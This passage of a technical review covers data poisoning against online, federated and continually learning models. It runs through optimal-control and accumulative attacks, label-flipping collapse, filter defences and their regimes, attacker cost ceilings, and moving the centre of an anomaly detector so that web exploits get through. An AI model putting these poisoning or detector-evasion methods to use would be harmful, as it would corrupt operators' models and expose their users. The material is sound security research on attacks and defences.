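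These budgets were large compared with the share of about 1% that Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack needed. When Wang and Chaudhuri recorded the positions that the Interval Attack chose, it could alter 10% of the image streams, 20% of the Spambase stream and 40% of the synthetic one. They also compared different attackers on the same online learner, but did not attack a model trained once on the same 400 examples. Their results are therefore good evidence that attackers gain by exploiting order, but weaker evidence that updating models are easier to corrupt than fixed ones.

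### Planning while the model changes

An attacker on a live service doesn't know what data will arrive next. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat poisoning as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system with the smallest total penalty. The state is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$, the current model and the clean example about to reach it. The attacker's action is an altered example $a_t$ that replaces $z_t$. The model updates to $f(\theta_t,a_t)$, and a new clean example arrives.

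At each step the attacker pays a running cost

$$g(\theta_t,z_t,a_t)=\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t).$$

Here $g_{\text{nef}}$ is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ is the penalty for altering the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t g(\theta_t,z_t,a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later terms less weight. With Zhang and colleagues' value of 0.99, a term 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the current one.

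The attacker approaches this by replanning after every update. Each plan is the series of alterations that minimizes the attacker's objective function over the next $h$ steps of a plausible future stream. Engineers call this method model predictive control and use it in cars and oil refineries. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation during the attack, in which reinforcement learning trains a neural network beforehand to choose an alteration for any state. They prove that having to estimate the data distribution handicaps the attacker less as the attacker sees more examples.

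Zhang and colleagues first tested the planning methods on a clustering model that keeps two centres and moves them towards incoming points. The clean points came from two overlapping groups around −1 and +1. The centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3, so the clean data pulled them away from the attacker's targets. The researchers compared the planning methods with a greedy attacker, who optimises only the current step, and a clairvoyant one, who knows the whole stream.

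| Attacker | Total cost after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Trained neural network | 1267 |
| Replanning | 1265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 |

Replanning cut the attacker's cost by 65%, while the greedy method cut it by 7%. The greedy attacker made only slight changes because, with a learning rate of 0.01, the penalty for a large change outweighs its benefit within one step. The attackers that planned ahead made large changes early to move the centres quickly towards the target, then needed only small changes to hold them there. The competitor in the mail example faces the same decision. Because each of the first six fake reports leaves $\theta$ below 0.5 and achieves nothing by itself, a competitor who judged every report by its immediate result would never begin.

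Zhang and colleagues also tested the attacks on ten real data streams, five with logistic regression and five with clustering, for 300 steps each. Replanning matched the clairvoyant attacker on the seven streams where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three it could plan only 20 steps ahead, and the trained network did better. The greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack on any of the ten. In most of the logistic regression tests, the attacks that planned ahead were doing worse overall than no attack at about the fiftieth step, but they made up the difference later.

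Zhang and colleagues limited replanning to 24 hours of computing for the 300 steps, or almost five minutes per altered example. That would be too slow for attacking a recommender that updates every minute. The neural network also took 24 hours to train, but it needs training only once, before the attack. A more serious limitation is that the attacker could alter every example that arrived. The term $g_{\text{per}}$ penalizes large changes but doesn't limit the share of examples the attacker can alter, so the results are hard to apply to a spammer who writes one message in a hundred.

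### Cheap attacks and a sudden collapse

Greedy attacks do much better when the attacker gives enough weight to future harm. Margiotta and colleagues keep the one-step horizon but multiply the harm done at the next step by a number that reflects how long the damage lasts. In the mail example, a fake report adds 0.1 to $\theta$ at once and a total of 1 over all later updates, so the right multiplier is 10. In their linear experiments it was about 50. Tuning this multiplier let their greedy attack nearly match a clairvoyant one, and it worked even when the model learned from single examples. The multiplier helps to explain why they and Zhang and colleagues disagree about greedy attacks, though the models in the two papers also differ in other ways.

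Margiotta and colleagues' attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs alone, which takes less computation. If $y^t$ is the correct label and $y^*$ is the answer the attacker wants, the altered label is

$$y^{\dagger}=(1-a)\,y^t+a\,y^*.$$

The attacker chooses $a$. A value of 0 leaves the label correct, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. If $a$ stays the same and the batches are very large, a linear model settles a fraction $a$ of the way from the correct function to the attacker's target. The running cost is then proportional to

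$$(1-a)^2+C\,a^2,$$

where $(1-a)^2$ measures how far the model still is from the target and $C$ is the price of altering labels. The cost is lowest at $a=1/(1+C)$.

Now suppose the attacker wants the model to give the opposite of every correct answer. The model's weights then settle at $1-2a$ times their correct values. If $C$ is above 1, $a$ is below a half, so the weights keep their signs and the model gets everything right. Once $C$ falls below 1, the weights change sign and accuracy drops from 100% to zero. At $C = 1.1$, accuracy is still perfect even though the weights have shrunk to about 5% of their correct values, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have no warning.

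With small batches the change is more gradual, but the attacker can succeed at a higher price. For a greedy attack on batches of $P$ examples, the model's average weights settle a fraction

$$d=\frac{1}{1+\frac{P}{P+2}\,C}$$

of the way to the target. The model reaches the halfway point at a price of 3 if it learns from one example at a time, 1.2 with batches of 10, and 1 with very large batches. The attacker gains because it can fit the alteration to a single example, whereas one setting for a whole batch has to be a compromise. An attacker who can choose a separate alteration for each example in a batch gets the single-example result at any batch size. Large batches therefore protect the model only against an attacker who has to treat the whole batch alike.

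Keeping the attacker's share of the traffic low gives better protection. If the attacker can alter only a fraction $\nu$ of each large batch and doesn't adjust for the clean examples, the effective penalty on its alterations rises from $C$ to $C/\nu$. An attacker with 1% of the traffic therefore needs $C$ to be a hundred times smaller to reach the same halfway point.

Margiotta and colleagues found similar collapses outside the linear theory. They attacked logistic regression and LeNet, a small neural network, on handwritten digits, and two larger image networks on pictures of cats and dogs. Only the final layer of the larger networks kept learning during the attack. Accuracy fell abruptly in all four models once the penalty on the attacker for altering data dropped below a critical level. These tests support the basic pattern, although the attacker altered whole batches and the networks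 had no defences.

### Damage that stays hidden until one update

An attack that lowers accuracy step by step gives the operator time to notice and stop training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, look for one that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until a single batch ruins the model. After one update with learning rate $\beta$ on a batch $S_T$, the loss on a validation set $S_{\text{val}}$ is approximately

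$$L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)-\beta\,\nabla L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)\cdot\nabla L(S_T;\theta_T).$$

Normally the gradients of the loss on $S_T$ and of the validation loss point in roughly the same direction, so training on $S_T$ lowers the validation loss. The attacker uses many earlier updates to change the model so that the gradients point in opposite directions. Training on $S_T$, an ordinary batch, then raises the validation loss, and larger gradients raise it more. Each altered batch must also improve the model on normal data, which keeps accuracy from falling much before $S_T$ arrives. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the effect over many states of the model lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to the data.

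Pang and colleagues call the preparation an accumulative phase and the final batch a trigger. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, it does its damage during training. It can consist of clean data, so the attacker may not need to send anything suspicious at the moment of collapse.

The best-known result comes from Pang and colleagues' simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute model updates from their own data and send them to a central server. The attacker prepared the model by altering these updates directly for 1,000 steps, while the simulation limited the size of the updates. One update on a clean batch then lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

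Someone who fakes clicks or sends spam can alter only the training data, and the one-step drop was much smaller under that restriction. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, a poisoned batch alone lowered the model's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Adding the accumulative phase and repeatedly improving the trigger increased the drop to 11.0 points. Also changing a setting in the victim's training algorithm increased it to 12.0, but an attacker who controls only the data couldn't do that. In the 11-point version, the preparation itself lowered accuracy by only about two points.

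Pang and colleagues note that two passes of poisoned data after 40 clean ones make up under 5% of all the data the model has received, but the attacker altered every example in those two passes. When the attacker could alter only 10% of the examples, the single-step drop was 6.2 points. A drop of that size would still hurt a service that deploys each update immediately. Cursor tests every new version of Composer before release and would probably detect it.

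### Attacks and theory since 2025

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extends the control formulation to a weaker attacker. The attacker supplies each incoming example with a fixed probability, which matches the traffic share $\nu$, and can't choose when. It still sees the current model before choosing each poisoned example. The growing use of feedback from untrusted users to train language models motivated the work.

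Bose and colleagues derive a limit on the average harm that any such attacker can do in the long run. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the harm at model $\theta$, then for any function $h$ the average can't exceed the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[h(\theta')]+\ell(\theta)-h(\theta)$$

over all models and permitted poison. The terms in $h$ cancel out over a long stream, because each new model is the starting point for the next update. Their update rule for estimating an average has the same form as the one in the mail example, and there the limit takes one line. Let the harm be $\theta$ itself and choose $h(\theta)=10\,\theta$. The expression becomes

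$$10\,(0.9\,\theta+0.1\,\nu z)+\theta-10\,\theta=\nu z,$$

which is at most $\nu$. However closely the competitor watches the filter, it can't keep the average of $\theta$ above its traffic share. With 5% of the verdicts, it can keep the company's mail in the spam folder at most 10% of the time.

The limit is harder to calculate for classifiers, and Bose and colleagues calculate it only for linear ones. On image tasks with poisoning rates from 1% to 5%, the attacks they tried did less harm than the limit allowed. Badly chosen learning rates and penalties made a model much more vulnerable to attack. They found the same in a linear model trained to predict how helpful people find a language model's answers. These results narrow the case against updating, because the danger depends heavily on how the operator sets the update rule.

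Other recent work concerns continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and has to retain the earlier ones. One common method is to store old examples in a replay buffer and mix them into later training. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) argues that this gives attackers a target that ordinary training lacks, because every later update uses the buffer. If one training example in five were a stored fake report, the operator's own replay would keep $\theta$ in the mail example fluctuating around 0.2 even after the competitor had stopped.

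Systems without a buffer are also open to attack. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who sees the data for only one task in the series and has no access to the model, which is much less than the four earlier papers assume. It also points out that most standard defences expect only a small fraction of the training data to be poisoned. When a model learns one task at a time, the poisoned fraction of a single task's data may be far larger.

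*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) returns to a stronger attacker, who knows the current model and data and tries to maximise the total excess error over all tasks so far. It separates infrequent attacks, which hit a fixed number of tasks however long the series runs, from frequent attacks, whose number grows in proportion to the length of the series. In the mail example, the effect of a fixed number of fake reports on the long-run average of $\theta$ shrinks towards zero, while the effect of a constant share of fake reports persists indefinitely.

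Not everyone accepts that updating favours the attacker. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning than models trained on a fixed dataset. It lists gradual poisoning over many learning cycles as a subject for future research, although Pang and colleagues had demonstrated one form of it in 2021.

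## The case that an updating model can be defended

An attacker can corrupt a model only with examples that the model learns from. In the mail example, the competitor's fake reports raised $\theta$ because the filter accepted them all. An operator who checks each example before the update can discard some of the poisoned ones, which leaves less damage to repair with honest data.

Wang and colleagues work out what such checks can achieve for online gradient descent. They describe a check by its feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, the set of labelled examples that the learner uses to update the model, discarding all others. The attacker knows $\mathcal{F}$ and may add up to $K$ examples, all from $\mathcal{F}$. The attack succeeds if the final weights are within a distance $\epsilon$ of a target $w^*$.

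### Which directions a filter leaves open

Suppose the spam filter records how pushy each message's wording is and how often the message names a certain company, both relative to the average message. Spam clusters around the point $(2,0)$ and legitimate mail around $(-2,0)$, so pushiness separates the two and the company's name is irrelevant. After training on clean data, the weights are $w=(1,0)$.

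With the logistic loss, each update adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights. A legitimate message at $(-2,0)$ therefore has the same effect as a spam message at $(2,0)$, and we can draw every example as an arrow $yx$ from the origin. The arrows for clean examples all end near $(2,0)$. An attacker who wants to reverse the filter, with $w^*=(-1,0)$, needs arrows that point left. Whether the attack can work depends on which arrows the feasible set contains, and Wang and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

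In the easy regime, the set contains a line segment that starts at the origin and runs in the direction the attacker needs. A very simple attack then works. After the clean stream, the attacker repeatedly sends

$$x_t=\gamma_t\,(w^*-w_t),\qquad y_t=+1,$$

where $\gamma_t$ keeps the example within the permitted length. Each of these examples removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the attack succeeds once

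$$K > C\log(\lambda/\epsilon),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of $w^*$ and $C$ depends on the learning rate and the permitted length. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a maximum length of 4, 24 poisoned messages take the weights from $(1,0)$ to within 0.2 of $(-1,0)$. Each further factor of ten in precision costs the attacker a little over 20 more.

In the hard regime, no number of examples is enough. This happens when all the permitted arrows lie in a convex region that contains no point in the attacker's direction. A region is convex if it contains the whole line between any two of its points. For example, if every permitted arrow points to the right, no combination of them adds up to a move to the left.

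The intermediate regime covers sets of permitted examples that include some pointing in the right direction but no short ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a single weight of 0.5, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1. An attacker who may choose any value up to 10 needs only one example, with a value of about 1.63. If the filter accepts only the value 10, the model already classifies that example so confidently that each copy barely moves the weight. They prove that the attacker then needs at least 8 copies, and at least 551 if the only permitted value is 20. These minimums are very loose, since running the update rule until the weight reaches 1 takes more than 200 copies in the first case and more than a million in the second. If the only permitted value is 2.5, the first copy carries the weight past the target to about 1.06, and no later copy can bring it back. The attack is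 "impossible" only in the sense that it cannot reach the exact target, and a real attacker would probably accept 1.06.

### Four filters

Wang and colleagues analyse four common filters. Two use the centroids $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the average positions of spam and legitimate mail in a set of clean messages collected beforehand. The threshold $\tau$ sets how strict these two are.

| Filter | Accepts an example if | Permitted arrows in the picture |
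|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | $\lVert x\rVert\le R$ | A disc around the origin |
| Labelling oracle | $\lVert x\rVert\le R$ and a trusted labeller chose $y$ | The right half of that disc |
| Distance to centroid | $\lVert x\rVert\le R$ and $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert\le\tau$ | A disc around $(2,0)$ |
| Slab | $\lVert x\rVert\le R$ and $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot(x-\mu_y)\rvert\le\tau$ | A vertical strip around $(2,0)$ |

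The norm limit is always in the easy regime, because a disc around the origin contains short vectors in every direction. A smaller $R$ slows the attack, but honest messages are about 2 away from the origin, so a limit below 2 would discard most of them.

The labelling oracle lets the attacker choose the message but not its label. Suppose the labeller calls every pushy message spam and every other message legitimate. Then no arrow points left, and the attacker can't reverse the filter. But the attacker can still use short arrows that point almost straight up to quickly train the filter to treat the company's name as a sign of spam. The contractor who attacked SpamBayes did much the same with correctly labelled spam that named a rival.

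With the distance filter and a threshold $\tau$ of 1.5, the disc lies entirely to the right of the origin, so a reversal is impossible. The attacker can still tilt the weights, but the steepest permitted arrow adds only about 1.1 to the company's weight for every 1 it adds to the weight for pushiness. Once $\tau$ exceeds 2, the disc includes the origin and reversal becomes easy.

The Slab filter measures only how far an example lies from its centroid along the line between the two centroids. With $\tau=6$, it accepts arrows whose horizontal part is between 0.5 and 3.5, which rules out a reversal just as firmly. But only the norm limit restricts the vertical part. If $R$ is 4, the steepest arrow adds almost 8 to the company's weight for every 1 it adds to pushiness. The Slab filter therefore gives much less protection than the distance filter against an attacker targeting one company.

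That weakness affects how to read the experiments, because most of Wang and colleagues' attacks aimed to reverse the best available model. They tested three of the filters but not the labelling oracle, because they had no suitable labelling function. In semi-online attacks, they added 100 poisoned examples to a stream of 8,000 images, or 200 to a stream of 10,000 film reviews. The norm limit was mostly weak. The distance filter moved through all three regimes as they loosened its threshold. The Slab filter did so only on the film reviews. It was strong on the other datasets, which were handwritten digits, pictures of bags and sandals, and breast cancer records.

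The filters also discard legitimate examples, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. Accuracy was usually highest at a moderate threshold, because a very strict filter left the model with little to learn from.

### Attacks throughout the stream

A fully online attacker has to cause errors while clean data keeps correcting the model. Wang and colleagues use two artificial problems to show how much the outcome depends on the data.

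The first problem has a single feature. Every honest example amounts to the same vector of length 1, and the filter lets the attacker send only the exact opposite vector. With a learning rate of 1, one honest example corrects a model that has just become wrong. The attacker can therefore cause at most about one error on honest data per poisoned example.

The second problem has 10,000 features, and each honest example contains only one of them. After every ten honest examples, the attacker inserts one that is spread over 1,000 features. It has the same norm as an honest example, so a norm limit wouldn't stop it. Each poisoned example damages up to 1,000 weights, while each honest example repairs one. Over a million honest examples, the attacker sends 100,000 poisoned ones and causes at least 500,000 errors with a probability above 99%.

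The difference between the two problems is due to margin, the distance between the best dividing line and the closest examples. With weights of total length 1, the best classifier has a margin of 1 on the first problem and only 0.01 on the second. When the margin is small, small errors in many weights are enough to change the classifier's answers.

Wang and colleagues then ran fully online attacks on the four real datasets, first with 10% of the stream poisoned and then with 20%. Even with 20% poisoned, the Slab filter kept the error rate low, and the distance filter typically kept it below the share of poisoned examples. With the norm limit alone, the error rate was high. The breast cancer records were the hardest to poison and the film reviews the easiest.

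Well-separated classes also make it easier to choose a threshold. If all honest spam lies within 1 of its centroid at $(2,0)$, a distance threshold of 1.5 accepts all of it and still excludes the origin. If honest spam lies up to 2.5 away, the operator has to choose between discarding some of it and accepting the attacker's points. Features that separate the two classes better could therefore protect the model more than a better filter would.

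### When honest data leave the permitted region

The centroids come from clean messages collected at the start, and the filter stays fixed while the model keeps learning. Wang and colleagues drew their examples at random from each dataset, so their clean data never drifted from those centroids.

Suppose spammers start naming the company, and the centre of honest spam moves from $(2,0)$ to $(2,2)$. A typical new spam message is 2 units from the old centroid, so a distance filter with a threshold of 1.5 discards it. The Slab filter accepts it because the move is perpendicular to the line between the centroids.

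Real drift is worse for both filters. Suppose fraudsters learn to write politely, so that scams now appear around $(-2,1)$, where messages used to be legitimate. Users correctly report them as spam, but each report lies about 4.1 from the spam centroid and has a Slab score of 16, above the limit of 6, so both filters discard it. The model keeps classifying the scams as legitimate, however many users report them.

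The guarantee for the hard regime leads directly to this failure because its proof doesn't depend on who sends the examples. If a fixed filter stops an attacker from reaching certain weights, it also stops honest users from reaching them, even when drift has made those weights correct. The protection is therefore most convincing when an operator can name in advance some changes that honest data will never require. For example, it's plausible that a spam filter should never learn to prefer pushy messages, but much less plausible that it should never change how it scores polite ones.

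The obvious remedy is to recompute the centroids from recent data, but that data may be poisoned. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on the data used to set up the filter. The attacker targets the distance filter by planting examples that pull a centroid towards the origin. If 100 honest spam messages are centred on $(2,0)$ and the attacker plants 10 examples labelled "spam" at $(-4,0)$, the centroid moves to about $(1.45,0)$. A filter with a threshold of 1.5 then accepts arrows in every direction, so the attacker can reverse the model. In the experiments, one planted example for every five clean ones broke the distance filter completely on three of the four datasets. The Slab filter still had a threshold that gave high accuracy on each dataset.

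An operator could instead have staff check a fresh sample before each rebuild, but this costs money and leaves the filter out of date between rebuilds. A drift detector could signal when a rebuild is due, provided the attacker can't trigger or suppress it. Updating the centroids only from messages that pass the current filter is cheaper and slows the attacker down. Results on anomaly detection show that the attacker's share of traffic then determines whether the attack succeeds.

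### How much of the stream an attacker can afford

Even a weak filter may be enough if the attacker controls very little of the data. The most detailed argument of this kind concerns federated learning, in which clients, such as phones or organisations, send updates to a server. Google's Gboard keyboard learns to predict the next word this way. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that leading attacks assume control of up to 25% of the clients, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its installed base of about a billion.

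Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much smaller shares of compromised clients plausible. An attacker who can only tamper with the data on phones might compromise up to 0.1% of clients, and one who breaks into phones and sends arbitrary updates might compromise up to 0.01%. For Gboard, those shares are still a million and 100,000 phones. They estimate that a device costs about $25, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, before the cost of breaking into them and avoiding detection. They argue that a team able to do all this would earn more from stealing passwords or bank fraud. The ceilings come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

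Within these limits, attacks did modest damage in most of their simulations. The system had no defence and simply averaged the updates:

| Dataset | No attack | Data tampering, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

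The table uses the accuracies from the paper's introduction. The paper's results section gives different drops in accuracy for FEMNIST, about 5 points from data tampering and 2 from altered updates. By the introduction's figures, altered updates lower accuracy by 9 or 10 points on two of the datasets, which is hard to call robust.

Norm-bounding, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a set limit, gave the stronger result. It kept the loss to 1 point or less at the plausible shares and was about as effective as defences that use far more resources. In a much longer attack, with 5,000 rounds of training and 0.1% of clients sending altered updates, the loss under norm-bounding was less than 5 points.

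A limit on length works in federated learning, although Wang and colleagues found it weak in their semi-online experiments, because attackers have very different access in the two settings. In the semi-online experiments, the attacker sends a long run of poison with no honest data in between. In federated learning, the server picks a few clients at random for each round. If it picks 50 and 0.1% of all clients are compromised, about 95% of rounds contain no poison, and honest updates have time to repair the damage.

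Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy, so a low share of compromised clients may not protect against a backdoor. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors with 1% to 10% of clients compromised, random client selection and no defence. They agree that idealised tests exaggerate the danger. In a simulation with 100 clients and 10 picked per round, an attacker would need to control 71 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four selected in a round. Under more realistic conditions, many backdoors became unstable or reduced ordinary accuracy enough for an operator to notice, but several still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. However, with only 100 clients, the smallest share that can be compromised is 1%, ten times the higher of Shejwalkar and colleagues' two ceilings.

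Chen and colleagues also list the security features of 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. Eleven of the platforms have no defence against poisoning, so their users rely largely on attackers having limited resources.

Other researchers have accepted the criticism and looked for attacks that avoid it. *BadSampler* (2024) describes an attack tested within Shejwalkar and colleagues' parameter ranges. *XFED* (2026) still puts the usual requirement for a successful attack at around 20% of clients and describes coordinating that many as impractical, so it studies compromised clients that work without coordinating.

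Fake clients challenge the cost argument more directly, because an attacker who can register them doesn't have to break into anyone's phone. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices them at about $1 each. In its simulation with 3,400 honest clients and norm-bounding, adding 179 fakes (5% of the total) lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and adding 850 (20%) lowered it by 7.5 points. At the same price, enough fakes to make up 5% of the clients in a service with a billion honest ones would cost about $53 million, so cheap fakes threaten small services far more than Gboard. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators already keep fake accounts out, and argue that a provider with millions of them should fix that before using federated learning.

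A mail provider can't rely on the same arithmetic, because one account can supply many examples. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack needed a share ten times the ceiling for tampering with data on phones, but a single sender could write its 101 messages in an afternoon. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each client contributes was very effective against data tampering. When each compromised phone could contribute at most 100 times the usual amount of data, the attack had a negligible effect even with 10% of phones compromised. A mail provider could limit how many reports it learns from per account, but this helps only if opening another account takes the attacker money or effort.

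## Does forgetting old data help the attacker?

A model has to forget old data to follow drift, but clean data it has forgotten can no longer counteract poison. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, cite an industrial test plant whose signals changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older one became useless until researchers retrained it. The operator of such a plant can't keep the old model, so it matters how much forgetting weakens security.

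In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how much effort it takes to attack an anomaly detection method simple enough to analyze exactly.

### A detector with a moving centre

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything else. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new ones. Centroid anomaly detection represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point $x$. It keeps the mean $c$ of the points it has learned from and accepts a new point if

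$$\lVert x-c\rVert\le r.$$

The detector learns only from the points it accepts, and it raises an alarm at the others. Security researchers have used the method to detect network intrusions, and engineers have used it on wireless sensor networks and jet engine vibrations.

In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the detector starts with $n$ honest points and keeps a fixed radius $r$. Operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms. A radius that adapted to the data would give attackers a second thing to poison.

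Suppose an attacker has an exploit, a request that takes over the server, and it lies outside the sphere of accepted points. The attacker first sends other requests that the detector accepts, which pull the centre towards the exploit until the sphere includes it. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement

$$D_i=\frac{(c_i-c_0)\cdot a}{r},$$

where $c_0$ is the original centre, $c_i$ is the centre after $i$ updates, and $a$ is the direction from the original centre to the exploit, as a vector of length 1. An exploit 1.18 radii from the original centre gets through once $D$ reaches 0.18.

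The best poisoned point lies as far in that direction as the detector allows, at $x=c_i+r\,a$. To place it there, the attacker must know the current centre. Kloft and Laskov assume this knowledge because anyone who can listen to the server's traffic can collect roughly the same data as the detector.

### An attacker who sends all the traffic

If the detector keeps all its data, the $i$-th poisoned point joins $n+i-1$ others and gets a weight of $1/(n+i)$:

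$$c_i=c_{i-1}+\frac{1}{n+i}\,(x_i-c_{i-1}).$$

The best poisoned point is exactly one radius from the centre, so it adds $1/(n+i)$ to the displacement. After $i$ such points,

$$D_i=\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n+i}\;\le\;\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The logarithm is the area under the curve $1/x$ from $n$ to $n+i$, and the sum fits just beneath that curve. Solving for $i$ gives the number of points the attacker needs:

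$$i\ge n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the displacement because each new point counts for less than the one before, as in the fast learning-rate decay that Wang and Chaudhuri tested. Nelson and Joseph first analysed this case in 2006. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues also found, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, that the attacker's progress is logarithmic in the number of points.

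The detector can instead hold the number of points at $n$ and remove something whenever it accepts a new point. The simplest rule to analyse is average-out, which removes a point's worth of the current mean:

$$c_i=c_{i-1}+\frac{1}{n}\,(x_i-c_{i-1}).$$

The running estimate $\theta$ in the mail example used this rule with $n=10$. Each poisoned point adds $1/n$ to the displacement, however many came before it, so $D_i=i/n$ and the attacker needs $nD$ points. With $n=1{,}000$, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,100 points if the detector keeps all its data and 3,000 if it uses average-out. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with a fixed window isn't secure against an attacker who controls all the traffic.

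Most people would expect a window to remove its oldest point. Kloft and Laskov note that the analysis is similar for this oldest-out rule, but working through the update shows that it is even weaker than average-out. Average-out removes a little poison with every update, because the mean already contains some. Oldest-out removes only honest points until the attacker has replaced the whole window, and during that time the displacement grows as $e^{i/n}-1$.

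| Displacement, in radii | All data kept | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 405 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | about 1,670 |

These are the numbers of poisoned points needed with $n=1{,}000$. Removing a random point works out the same as average-out on average.

Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the window varied. They simulated 500 attack steps against a window of 100 points, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The attacker still moved the centre at a steady rate, and the rate increased with the number of dimensions. In the highest dimensions, removing the nearest point was less secure than average-out.

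A displacement of three radii is an extreme case, so the gap between 19,100 and 3,000 makes forgetting look more dangerous than it is likely to be in practice. At that distance, all the original honest traffic would lie outside the sphere and the detector would raise an alarm at every ordinary request, but the site's operators would notice the problem long before then.

### When honest traffic keeps arriving

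A real server also receives honest requests, which pull the centre back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$, the traffic share. With average-out, a poisoned point adds $1/n$ to the displacement. Honest points are centred on $c_0$, so an honest point reduces the displacement by $D/n$ on average. The expected change per update is therefore

$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)\,D}{n}.$$

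The change is positive when $D$ is small and becomes zero at

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

This is the ceiling on the expected displacement, however long the attack lasts. It is 0.11 radii if the attacker controls 10% of the traffic, 0.25 with 20% and 1 with half. In the mail example, the competitor couldn't keep the average of $\theta$ above $\nu$, because a fake report never counted for more than 1. The ceiling is higher here because the attacker can place each new point a full radius beyond the centre's current position.

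The window length $n$ doesn't appear in the ceiling. It does appear in Kloft and Laskov's formula for the whole course of the attack,

$$E(D_i)=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right],$$

where it sets the speed. With 10% of the traffic, the centre gets halfway to the ceiling after about 770 requests if the window holds 1,000 and about 7,700 if it holds 10,000. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulating 500,000 updates with a window of 100,000 and a traffic share of 5%, and the simulated centre followed the predicted curve closely.

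They describe this ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential result for a detector that keeps all its data, but the exponential result assumes that the attacker sends all the traffic, while the ceiling assumes a limited share. If both detectors receive the same mixed traffic, they have the same ceiling. Keeping all the data replaces $n$ with the growing number $n+i$ in the expected change, but the change is still zero at $\nu/(1-\nu)$. Forgetting only gets the attacker there sooner. Starting from 1,000 honest points and with 10% of the traffic poisoned, the centre covers 90% of the distance to the ceiling after about 2,600 requests with the window, and after about 11,900 if the detector keeps everything.

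Forgetting also speeds up recovery. Once the attacker stops, a detector with a window of 1,000 points needs about 690 honest requests to halve the displacement. The detector that kept everything has about 12,900 points when the attack stops, so it needs another 12,900 honest ones.

### Twenty exploits against a web server

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of traffic to a web server at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They randomly sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests. Their attacks were 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems with permission. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

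The attack is harder than its geometry alone would make it, because each poisoned point has to be a real request. Finding the byte string that best matches a chosen point is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov found close enough matches by joining pieces of normal requests, and they suggest hiding the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. The resulting requests can be long enough to look suspicious.

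In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the traffic. The detector kept a window of 250 points and removed the nearest neighbour of each new point it added. Replacing between 2% and 35% of the window was enough to get each exploit accepted. This took between 5 and 88 requests, even though the approximations roughly halved the speed of the attack compared with the theory for average-out.

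They then calculated the traffic share that each exploit would need. Setting the ceiling equal to the required displacement gives

$$\nu=\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

Kloft and Laskov summarise the share of traffic the exploits needed as 5 to 20 percent, although the values they list run from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 exploits needed at least 13%. The last two columns below give the results of the full-control formulas for three of the exploits, with $n=1{,}000$.

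| Exploit | Displacement needed, in radii | Traffic share needed | Points if all data kept | Points with average-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 60 | 58 |
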